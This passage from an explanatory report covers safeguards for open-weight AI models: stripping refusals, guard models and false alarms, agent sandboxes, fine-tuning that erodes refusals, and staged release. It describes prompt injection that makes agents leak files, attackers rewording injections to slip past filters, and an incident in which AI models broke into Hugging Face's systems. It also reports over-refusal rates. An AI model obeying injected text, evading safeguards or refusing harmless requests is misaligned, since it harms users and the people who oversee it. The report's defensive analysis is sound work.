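Safer answers could give someone like the nurse with the overdose lesson less reason to switch to a model without safeguards, though no study has tested this. Supportive wording alone won't be enough, since someone with an innocent question may find a kind refusal just as useless as a curt one. With the PSYCHOSAFE system prompt, Qwen 3.5 wrote better refusals, but it also refused 24% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, up from 13.2%.

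The second possible benefit is that a model's protective habits might remain after a user removes its refusals. Someone who removes a model's safeguards usually wants it to stop declining requests and has no particular reason to remove its knowledge of overdose symptoms or its habit of suggesting a helpline. If those habits remain, the model could still protect a teenager who finds it on the family computer.

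This is a conjecture. There seem to be no published measurements of how often stripped models give warnings or crisis referrals, and the nearest studies give mixed evidence. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training on several kinds of data survived stripping better in a small model than training in refusals alone, but it measured refusals, not warnings or referrals. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) found that stripping two models also changed their behavior on a task the originals had never refused, making one express more confidence and the other less. Developers therefore can't assume that stripping changes only refusals, and a model that has become more confident might give fewer warnings.

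Even if the conjecture is right, only part of a safer answer is likely to survive the removal of safeguards. Leaving out a dangerous detail is close to refusing, so a model may stop doing so once its refusals are removed, but still include danger signs. It might then suggest a dose and list the symptoms of an overdose. That is better than the dose alone if someone acts on the symptoms, but ChatGPT gave Nelson the same combination of warning and help.

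A developer could test this with little effort. Rein and colleagues are releasing half of their conversations, along with the scoring criteria. The developer could run these conversations on an open-weight model and on already published versions with the safeguards removed, to see how many referrals and calming responses remain. The same comparison with questions about drugs would show whether the warnings remain too. Until someone runs these tests, a developer should count the benefit of safer answers only for people who keep the original model.

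### Requests aimed at other people

Safer answers work when the person asking also wants to avoid the harm. Someone who wants to hurt another person is asking for the harm itself, so removing the dangerous part often leaves nothing useful. For example, a model can't write a safer version of a letter designed to empty a pensioner's bank account, and even general advice on making such letters convincing would help the fraudster.

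Under OpenAI's policy, a model should politely refuse when someone states a clear intention to cause harm, even if it would normally give the information. A developer can make the refusal more useful by adding an explanation or an alternative, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) tries to do, but protecting the victim still depends on the refusal.

A referral can occasionally help even here, if the person has some wish to stop. *Warning Message Content Increases Help Seeking* (2026) describes a trial on the dark web, a part of the internet that hides its users' identities. People who searched for child sexual abuse images saw a warning with a link to ReDirection, a programme that helps people stop viewing them, and the content of the warning increased the number who sought help. Some of these people risked losing their families, jobs and freedom, and the warnings could appeal to their fear of that loss.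 A model could offer a similar referral to someone who is afraid of what they might do to a partner or child, though a professional fraudster has little reason to take one.

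## Protective tools shipped beside the model

Refusals and safer answers are part of the model's weights. A developer can also publish separate programs that run beside the model, such as a filter that checks its answers or a sandbox that limits which files it can access. Anyone can leave these programs out, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* still describes them as useful against accidents and unsophisticated misuse, and to developers who build products on the model.

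A protective tool works only while users leave it running. They have good reason to keep a sandbox that stops the model from deleting their photos, but a filter that blocks their own requests gives them a reason to remove it.

### How a guard model works

Most guard models learn their rules from thousands of labelled examples, so changing the rules means training the guard again. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a guard that instead reads the rules each time it makes a decision. A school that runs a homework helper on an open-weight model could use it like this:

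1. The school writes a policy in plain language. It might ban sexual content and instructions for making weapons, but allow questions about wars and sex education.
2. A pupil sends a message, and the school's software passes the policy and the message to the guard.
3. The guard writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict on whether the message breaks the policy.
4. The software acts on the verdict. It can pass the message on, block it or alert a teacher. OpenAI leaves this choice to whoever runs the software.
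5. If the message goes through, the main model drafts an answer, and the guard checks the draft before the pupil gets it.

Checking the answer as well as the question helps because an innocent-looking question can draw a harmful answer. The school can read the guard's written reasoning to find out why it blocked something, and then reword the policy. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material that doesn't reflect the policy.

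### Accuracy and false alarms

In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 systems for screening requests and answers, none of which they sell. The smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 89% of 1,100 harmful requests and flagged none of 300 harmless ones. It caught 99% of the requests about hacking but only 71% of the hate speech.

Waibl and colleagues left borderline cases out of their test. In *Exstill*, Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026) measured false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful, using the PHTest collection and the thousand hardest prompts from OR-Bench. In the table, the results for harmful and plainly harmless requests come from Waibl and colleagues, and the other two columns come from *Exstill*.

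| Guard model | Harmful requests caught | Plainly harmless requests flagged | PHTest prompts flagged | Hardest OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion weights | 89.0% | 0.0% | 17.8% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion weights | 92.7% | 0.7% | 29.2% | 72.7% |
| Llama Guard 4, 12 billion weights | 70.4% | 2.0% | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Manohararajah and Thangarasa are developing a competing guard, which flagged fewer of the OR-Bench prompts than any of these, so they had some incentive to choose tests on which the others do badly. But the gap between 0% and 90.5% for the same guard is mostly due to the different prompts. Someone who uses a model for recipes and spreadsheets will see few false alarms. The older Llama Guard 3 flagged fewer than 0.1% of requests and answers on five sets of ordinary tasks, such as maths, coding and general questions, according to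 *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026).

People who work with sensitive subjects will have more harmless text blocked by guard models. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) found that a small version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, while Google's ShieldGemma blocked 1.3%. General-purpose models make similar mistakes when used as guards. In an example from *Safety-Flag* (2026), a Llama model and a Mistral model both flagged a sentence in which a person described how hard and how freeing it was to come out to their parents.

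In an internal OpenAI test, the smaller version of gpt-oss-safeguard scored 43.6%, much lower than 89%, and the guard OpenAI uses for its own products scored 52.2%. But this test gave the guard several policies at once and counted a verdict as correct only if it was right under all of them. An operator with many policies should test them together before relying on the guard.

A person at home who never makes a harmful request gets only false alarms from a guard that checks their requests. A guard that checks the model's answers is more useful to them because it might catch dangerous advice they didn't ask for.

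### Running a guard at home

The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, according to TechInformed. The smaller gpt-oss model needs about the same amount, so keeping both loaded takes about twice the memory, which many home computers don't have. The guard's reasoning also adds a delay. Waibl and colleagues measured about half a second per check through an online service, so checking both the request and the answer adds about a second. A home computer could well be slower.

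OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale. Even though it uses small, fast classifiers to select which content its reasoning guard checks, safety reasoning has used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches.

Small guards suit home computers better. The smallest Qwen3Guard takes up about 1.2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and it caught slightly more harmful requests than gpt-oss-safeguard in the test by Waibl and colleagues. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes a guard half that size that scored within 1.4 points of the best of several much larger ones. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes one that takes about 22 milliseconds per check on a neural processing unit, a low-power AI chip in some newer laptops. It wrongly flagged only one of 238 harmless texts, but the test covered only the field its makers had built it for.

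A probe can add even less to the cost of running a model. It is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity as the model runs, so it needs very little extra computation. Anthropic screens all traffic with one and sends suspicious exchanges to stronger checks. It estimates that the whole system adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, according to Manohararajah and Thangarasa. Building a probe requires access to the model's internals, which anyone with open weights has but customers of a closed model don't. Each probe works with only one model, so the model's developer is in the best position to train one and publish it with the weights. People who fine-tune the model may then need to retrain the probe.

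### Agents that act on the user's computer

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by using software, for example by opening files, running commands and browsing the web. Its mistakes can destroy the user's work, whereas a chatbot's mistakes leave the user with a bad answer. Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions that the agent may treat as coming from its user. For example, hidden text on a web page might tell it to send the user's tax return to a stranger. Training reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. Manohararajah and Thangarasa report that in one test allowing 15 attempts per scenario, an estimated 8.5% of attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 27% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

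Web access can also weaken a model's refusals. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) found that a small Qwen model refused 96% of one set of harmful requests when it worked alone, but only 55% when it could search the web. Instructions to consider safety first raised the rate to 77%. The paper tested small models that are now old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but an agent still needs protection that doesn't depend on the model's own judgment.

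| Tool | What it does | Why a user might switch it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Confines the agent to chosen folders, programs and websites | A task needs something outside it |
| Permission prompt | Pauses the agent until the user approves a risky step | It interrupts too often |
| Undo function | Keeps earlier copies of files that the agent changes | The copies fill the disk |
| Log | Records what the agent did | The record contains private information |
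| Filter on incoming text | Looks for hidden instructions in web pages and emails | It blocks a harmless page |
| Filter on the user's requests | Blocks requests that break a policy | It blocks something the user wants |

Only the request filter is meant to block what a user asks for. The other tools help the agent do what its user intended, mainly by guarding against accidents and attacks by outsiders. Even a fraudster would want them, but they don't protect the fraudster's victims.

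Older software suggests that people keep a protection if it serves them and rarely gets in their way. Web browsers run the code on each page in a sandbox by default, and most people never notice it. Windows Vista asked for permission so often that many people approved requests without reading them or turned the prompts off. Microsoft reduced the number of prompts in Windows 7. Some drivers also disconnected the seat-belt interlock, even though it protected them.

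Default settings also matter because people who install an agent will probably keep most of them. Similarly, many developers who use models stripped of their safeguards take the one that a popular registry offers first, though this comparison is indirect because it doesn't involve AI agents. The makers of agent software could test the idea by asking volunteers to share which protections they have switched off.

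If the idea is right, an agent should come with its sandbox switched on and ask permission only for steps the user can't reverse, such as sending an email or making a payment. A guard could help decide when to ask. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes one that checks an agent's actions against a policy the user can edit. It takes about 240 milliseconds per review and was right in 93.7% of cases. At that rate, an agent that takes 100 actions would get about six wrong verdicts, so the guard could reduce permission prompts but couldn't replace the sandbox.

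Filters for hidden instructions have similar limits. In tests by Waibl and colleagues, the detector PIGuard caught 92.1% of injected instructions and raised false alarms on 0.3% of harmless texts. The general-purpose models they tried caught at most 69.2%, but the researchers had asked those models to look for harmful content, not injected instructions. The tests didn't involve working agents, and a real attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version gets through. If one does, a sandbox limits the damage, because an agent that can't open the folder of tax returns can't send them to anyone. The log and backup copies should also be kept where the agent can't change them.

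These protections come from the program that runs the model, not from the weights, and that program sets the defaults. A developer that expects people to use its model as an agent should therefore publish a program with the protections already switched on, and encourage the makers of popular local software to do the same. It should also tell users what a sandbox doesn't cover, because someone who feels safe may give the agent their email password, and an undo function can't recall an email the agent has sent.

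### Developers who serve other people

A business that builds a product on an open-weight model has better reasons to keep a filter than a person running the model at home. The filter protects the business from complaints, bad publicity and legal trouble. Customers can't switch it off, because it runs on the business's servers. So a filter that most home users would leave out could still protect many people.

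These businesses need ready-made tools. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), a report on a meeting of more than 45 experts, points out that most companies that sell access to closed models build some filtering into the service. A developer using an open model has to find and connect the parts. The report also found that the available tools often duplicate one another or don't work together, which makes safety more expensive. A small firm may decide to do without these tools. A model's developer can make this less likely by publishing a guard that it has tested with the model, along with sample policies and working code.

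The firm also needs advice on what to do with the guard's verdicts. Suppose a shop's chatbot receives 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. A guard that catches 89% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones will flag 89 harmful messages and about 500 harmless ones, so roughly 85% of the flagged messages are harmless. Waibl and colleagues found no false alarms when they tested gpt-oss-safeguard on 300 requests, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.3%, so this could still happen with it. If the shop blocked every flagged message, it would annoy many more customers than it stopped misusers. It could instead send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate guard or to a member of staff.

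### Refusals lost in harmless fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can remove many of a model's refusals. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on harmless material from up to five fields. In 15 of 16 cases, the model then refused fewer harmful requests. The table gives the average refusal rate on seven tests and the change in percentage points after three kinds of training.

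| Model | Refusal rate before | After maths | After code | After general instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 |

A developer can't predict how many refusals a model will lose from the subject of the training data alone. Training on code removed most of the smaller Llama model's refusals but hardly affected Qwen3's. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that training on harmless data disrupts the mechanism that directs a model's output towards a refusal, which would also explain why developers can often restore the lost refusals.

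The loss is easy to miss because the model improves at its intended task. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its score on medical exam questions held steady, but its refusal rate on a standard safety test fell by 29.5 points.

General safety tests can miss the problem too, so a business has to test for the harms its own product could cause. In another case, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but on prompts designed to draw out unfair lending decisions, the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. Repairs raised the general refusal rate to 97.5%, higher than before the fine-tuning, yet 83.3% of the lending answers still cited such traits. The original model had already cited them in most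 of its answers, so restoring its refusals could not have made its lending decisions fair.

Safety testing also has to include reading some of the model's answers, because a refusal rate doesn't show what they contain. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini that still refused most harmful requests but, in one answer, threatened to kill the user for voting. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that automatic safety verdicts become unreliable when fine-tuning makes a model incoherent.

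Seth and colleagues published a library of tools that includes tests and repairs. One kind of repair patches the finished weights in seconds, using reference copies of the model. Another repeats the fine-tuning with an added safety constraint, which takes hours and requires the original training examples. A third trains the finished model to stop giving harmful answers. In the worst case, which was the smaller Llama model trained on code, these repairs raised the refusal rate from 13.6% to 68.0%, 89.0% and 99.1% respectively.

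The highest refusal rate isn't necessarily the best result. The original model refused 78.1% of harmful requests, and a repaired model that refuses far more may also have started refusing harmless ones. One repair method reduced a model's score on school mathematics to zero. After any repair, a developer should therefore test how the model responds to both harmful and harmless requests, and how well it performs ordinary tasks.

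Prevention may be easier. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) scores training examples by how much they weaken a model's safety, so a developer could drop the worst ones before training. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) limits how much fine-tuning can change the model's weights and internal activity.

Fine-tuning the main model doesn't alter a separate guard model, so a business that uses one keeps some protection even if it never notices that the main model's refusals have weakened. The developer of an open-weight model can help by publishing the guard and a short safety test together, with a reminder to run the test again after any fine-tuning.

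### Watermarks and fingerprints

Some tools help people trace where harm came from rather than prevent it. A watermark is a hidden signal in a model's text, images or sound that software can detect. A model fingerprint is a pattern that identifies a model, or the earlier model that someone built it from.

Users of an open-weight model can easily avoid text watermarks. The program running the model normally adds the watermark as the model writes, so users can skip that step, according to Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, which came out of a 2024 workshop. At that time, developers had no workable way to build a text watermark into the weights. Watermarks for images, sound and video looked more promising.

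The UK AI Security Institute accepts that people can get around model fingerprints with some effort, but compares them to human fingerprints in criminal investigations. Police still catch some burglars by their fingerprints because not all burglars wear gloves. Similarly, most people who misuse a model may not bother to remove its fingerprints, or may not know it has any.

Researchers can use a watermark to estimate the minimum number of messages a model wrote. If 200 of 1,000 scam messages carry one model's watermark, that model probably wrote at least 200 of them. The other 800 might come from people, other models or the same model without its watermark. A change in the count over time could be due to a change in how many people remove the watermark.

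Fingerprints could also help researchers estimate how much harm comes from stripped models, if investigators could identify the model behind a fraud and tell whether someone had altered it. Hosting sites could use fingerprints to recognise a stripped model uploaded under a new name. The UK AI Security Institute thinks the main obstacle is getting the sites that distribute models to adopt such methods.

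Most honest users would have little reason to remove a mark that identifies only the model, because it would barely affect them. A mark that identified the person would help investigators more, but it would take away the privacy that leads many people to run a model at home, and they would soon look for a copy without the mark.

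## Harms that a single user could cause on a large scale

Harms such as fraud add up case by case, so a safeguard that stops half of the frauds prevents about half of the damage. But one successful biological attack could do more damage than many thousands of frauds, so the chance that anyone succeeds matters more than the number of people who try.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose *n* people each try to cause a disaster with a model's help, and each has a probability *p* of succeeding. Each person fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so:

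**Chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ**

| People who try | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 0.05% |
| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.001% |

If 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of causing a disaster, stopping half of them barely changes the chance that at least one succeeds. The developer would have to stop 990 of them to bring that chance down to about 10%. Stopping half does cut the expected number of successes from ten to five, which is a large benefit if the tenth attack would do as much damage as the first.

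When each person's chance of carrying out an attack is tiny, stopping half of them halves the overall chance, but the remaining risk may still be too large to accept. For example, if 500 new people try each year and together have a 0.05% chance of carrying out an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is 500 deaths a year, and the chance of at least one attack reaches about 1% in 20 years.

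Refusals probably help less than these figures suggest, because the extra effort they add mostly stops the people who were least likely to succeed. Data filtering can lower everyone's chance of success, but the reduction has to be large. If 1,000 people try, cutting each person's chance from 1% to 0.5% still leaves a 99.3% chance that at least one of them causes a disaster. Cutting each person's chance to 0.01% lowers the overall chance to 9.5%.

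The formula assumes that each person succeeds or fails independently, which isn't quite true of people using the same weights. Suppose the 1% instead reflects doubt about whether the model is capable enough to help anyone. Then there is a 99% chance that everybody fails, however many people try. In that case, the developer can learn much more by testing the model than by estimating the number of misusers.

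For harms on this scale, the developer's main decision is therefore whether to release the weights. Which safeguards to ship with them comes second.

### Marginal risk and how it accumulates

Developers often base the release decision on marginal risk, which is what the release adds to existing dangers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a method for assessing it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises in six steps. For scam emails, an analyst would:

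1. specify the threat, including who would send the emails and to whom
2. estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models
3. examine the existing defences
4. look for evidence that releasing the weights would add to the fraud
5. consider how hard it would be to defend against the addition
6. state the assumptions and the uncertainty.

Email filters can catch scams whether a person or a model wrote them, so existing defences already cover part of this risk. Those defences offered little protection against sexual images of real people made with fine-tuned image models, and open release created a new danger there.

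An estimate of how much harm an open model adds depends on what the model is compared with. An open model may be no more capable than a closed one already on sale, but the closed model's developer can monitor and ban its customers, so treating the two as equivalent exaggerates what misusers can already do. But a closed model's safeguards may work badly, so an analyst should test them too.

A more serious weakness is that small additions accumulate. If each new release raises the existing risk by 10%, the risk after ten releases is 2.6 times what it was at the start. Yet every developer could truthfully say that its own model had added little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of this effect.

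A developer can guard against this by also setting an absolute limit, which does not rise when rivals release more dangerous models. But marginal risk still matters both below and above that limit, because withholding a model prevents very little harm if an equally dangerous one is already available for download.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

Testing a model as released shows what it does with its refusals intact. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI also tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained private versions of the larger model to stop refusing, then trained them further to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

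They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

| Test | Result for the worst-case version of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to biological threats | One point better than o3 and about equal to Moonshot's Kimi K2 |
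| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse than o3 and human experts, slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Solving problems with unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse than o3, better than the other open models |
| Professional-level hacking competitions | Worse than o3, and little better than before the extra training |
| Attacks on simulated networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

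Removing the model's refusals brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Much of the improvement in biology came from this change and from access to a web browser. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the worst-case versions performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in either field. OpenAI judged that releasing it was unlikely to significantly advance open models' biological abilities, though Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that the release might advance them slightly.

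This was a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate, but it was not the worst case. The training sets were fairly small and the software around the model was simple. The team also didn't try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Most of the biology tests substituted harmless tasks for dangerous ones, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt about what the model could do in a real laboratory.

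OpenAI didn't give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

The hacking tests also show that persistence can make up for a low success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts in private, but defenders would probably notice that many attempts on a live system.

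METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI said it adopted nine. METR considered six urgent, and judged that OpenAI had carried out five of those and partly addressed the sixth, which was to set clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't reveal them. Outsiders can therefore check many of the scores but not how close those scores came to stopping the release.

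METR's review was deliberately limited to improvements that OpenAI could make within 14 working days, and it didn't consider whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It also didn't consider that a biology company might retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and then publish a version that others could misuse. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish, though METR says this process didn't change its conclusions.

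### Testing in proportion to the danger

Few developers test this thoroughly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) proposed four evaluation practices that account for the particular risks of open weights. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none. Because the review covered evaluation practices, it shows that developers of the other models had weaker grounds for thinking them safe, not that the models were dangerous.

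Expecting every developer to spend what OpenAI spent would be wasteful, since most open models are far behind the best ones. Tse and colleagues suggest matching the effort to a model's abilities:

- A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring of its effects.
- A model about equal to them needs standard tests and shared safety guidance.
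- A model well below them needs only simplified tests.

They also recommend retesting whenever something important changes, such as the training data or the model's ability to use tools. Results from an earlier model may not apply to a new one, even if both have the same name.

### How far open models lag in hacking

If open models trail closed ones by a predictable interval, defenders can use that time to prepare. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking ability, shorter than the six to ten months AISI had found for models released between January and September 2025.

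AISI tested models on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. AISI also tested models in simulated company networks, including on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. There, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it had fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks had no active defenders.

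CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to Opus 4.6's. The open models were cheaper. A long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. Refusals had little effect on the tests. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally declined a task, AISI asked again.

The lag was larger for some advanced skills. AISI and CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading US models but ahead of GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 flaws with their safeguards off.

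These measurements don't predict the next release or cover the lag in biology, which AISI didn't test here. A lag of several months is useful only if defenders have access to the stronger closed models and use the time to fix what those models find.

### The delayed release of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would withhold the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said this was, as far as he knew, the first time a Chinese company had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

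Z.AI trained *GLM-5.3* to find flaws, but the model's ability grew faster than the company expected. The model page gives its scores on two tests, one for finding known flaws and the other for turning flaws into working attacks.

| Model | Finding flaws | Building attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Fable 5, closed | 83.8% | 78.0% |

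The second column is more worrying. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score through additional training of the same underlying model. The test of building attacks used the same 41 Chrome flaws on which Kimi K3 had just done poorly, so Kimi K3's result was reassuring for only a few weeks.

The delay gave defenders some time to prepare. Z.AI published a list of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of Linux. But two weeks is a short time to write and test fixes for so many flaws, and many people install updates late. A developer that announces the length of a delay in advance has also more or less promised to release the model, so the delay is a weak test of whether to release it at all.

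Z.AI has since published the weights, which were recently downloaded about 410,000 times a month. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Publishing a fix can thus alert attackers to the flaw, so defenders also need to deliver updates faster.

### Release zones and stages

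Z.AI later helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which assigns models to three zones and cites GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Broadly acceptable, even if others strip the model or train it for harm | Release the weights with documentation, and follow reports of their effects |
| Yellow | Tolerable with added measures by the developer and hosting sites | Release in stages, restrict access to vetted users, or host the model while evaluating a release |
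| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release and evaluate the model again |

To choose a zone, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what they could make it do and how well society could withstand the damage. An open model should reach the yellow or red zone at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't limit who uses it. The same model might be too dangerous today but acceptable after hospitals and power companies improve their defences.

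The zones make developers consider options between publishing a model and withholding it, but leave a lot to judgment. Tse and colleagues give no formula for combining the four considerations and accept that developers will reach different conclusions about the same model. A company that wants to release its model can easily choose yellow over red. If a developer moves a model to the red zone after releasing it, only others, such as hosting sites and defenders, can still reduce the harm.

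Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* proposes a similar approach. The company, which publishes the open-weight Inkling models, would start by giving a limited group access to a hosted model. Vetted defenders could find and repair weaknesses, and vetted safety researchers could study the model's internals. The company would then open access to the public and monitor use. Users could also fine-tune the model on the company's servers, which would give them many of the benefits of open weights while still letting the company cut off anyone who misuses the model.

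Each step would depend on evidence about the model and about society's defences, and the weights might never be released. Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence would justify each step or how to measure whether defences are ready. It also sells a hosted fine-tuning service, so it has a commercial interest in one of the stages it recommends.

Thinking Machines applied part of this approach to Inkling. It ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and trained versions of the model that no longer refused harmful requests. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. Because this standard compares each release only with models already available, it can't prevent risk from accumulating over many releases. The company accepts that it will need a different approach as its models become more capable.

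*Beyond the Binary* and Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* also favour tiers with stricter conditions for more advanced models. Disagreement is sharper over whether a developer should keep some weights private indefinitely.

### The case for withholding some models

The argument for withholding a model starts from the fact that its developer can still release it later but cannot undo a release. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) therefore urged developers of highly capable models to look for safer ways to provide the benefits of openness.

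The argument is stronger for biological weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it couldn't rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make weapons such as biological ones. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* predicted that other companies had such models or would soon have them. A closed model's developer can at least watch for people who seek this help, but with an open model, many people can try in private. By the calculation above, a disaster might then be likely even if each person had only a small chance of success.

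Defenders also can't repair people the way they repair software. *Some thoughts on open-source AI* calls human bodies "a roughly fixed and very vulnerable attack surface". Its main concern is that countries such as North Korea could become able to kill billions, and it says that fear of terrorists is easy to overdo. The essay favors having open models lag a year or two behind the best closed ones, so that governments and scientists have time to evaluate the risks and prepare, but it doesn't call for an end to open models.

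That would be several times the lag AISI measured for hacking. Because developers of open models compete with one another, maintaining the longer lag would probably take rules or an agreement.

### The case against restriction

Opponents of restriction reply that it weakens those who defend against attacks. Their best example is from July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face wanted AI help to investigate, but safeguards on leading US models blocked its requests. It used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios. Few companies know in advance that they will need such help, so a scheme that takes weeks to vet each defender could be too slow for many of them.

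Defenders who have a model's weights can also inspect it, adapt it to their own systems and keep using it if the supplier changes its rules. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that relying on one private company for the security of essential international infrastructure "is not a tenable equilibrium", according to 4o4 AI's *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Lambert accepts that it may eventually be wrong to release some models because of their hacking ability, but he wants better measurements first, including of how much defenders can repair while access is private.

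The other main objection concerns power. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Brooks (2025) warns of a "digital feudalism" in which people depend on services they can't meaningfully inspect, adapt or control. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) compares AI with the internet, where open infrastructure let researchers and businesses build without asking permission. If scientists can reach the best models only by joining a few secretive companies, research is no longer open. Konwinski thinks many of the decisions leading to this are rational and well-intentioned, but that their effects compound.

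Withholding models raises the same problem as marginal risk, in reverse. Each decision to withhold a model may concentrate power only slightly, but the total could still become large and hard to undo. Waiting is therefore less reversible than its supporters suggest.

Companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger of open ones, and companies that publish weights have just as much reason to play it down. Three days after Z.AI announced GLM-5.3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such hacking skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI sells closed models that compete with Z.AI's. In an earlier statement quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the AI researcher Andrew Ng accused companies that would rather not compete with open source of exaggerating the danger to win licensing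 rules.

### Where the two sides differ

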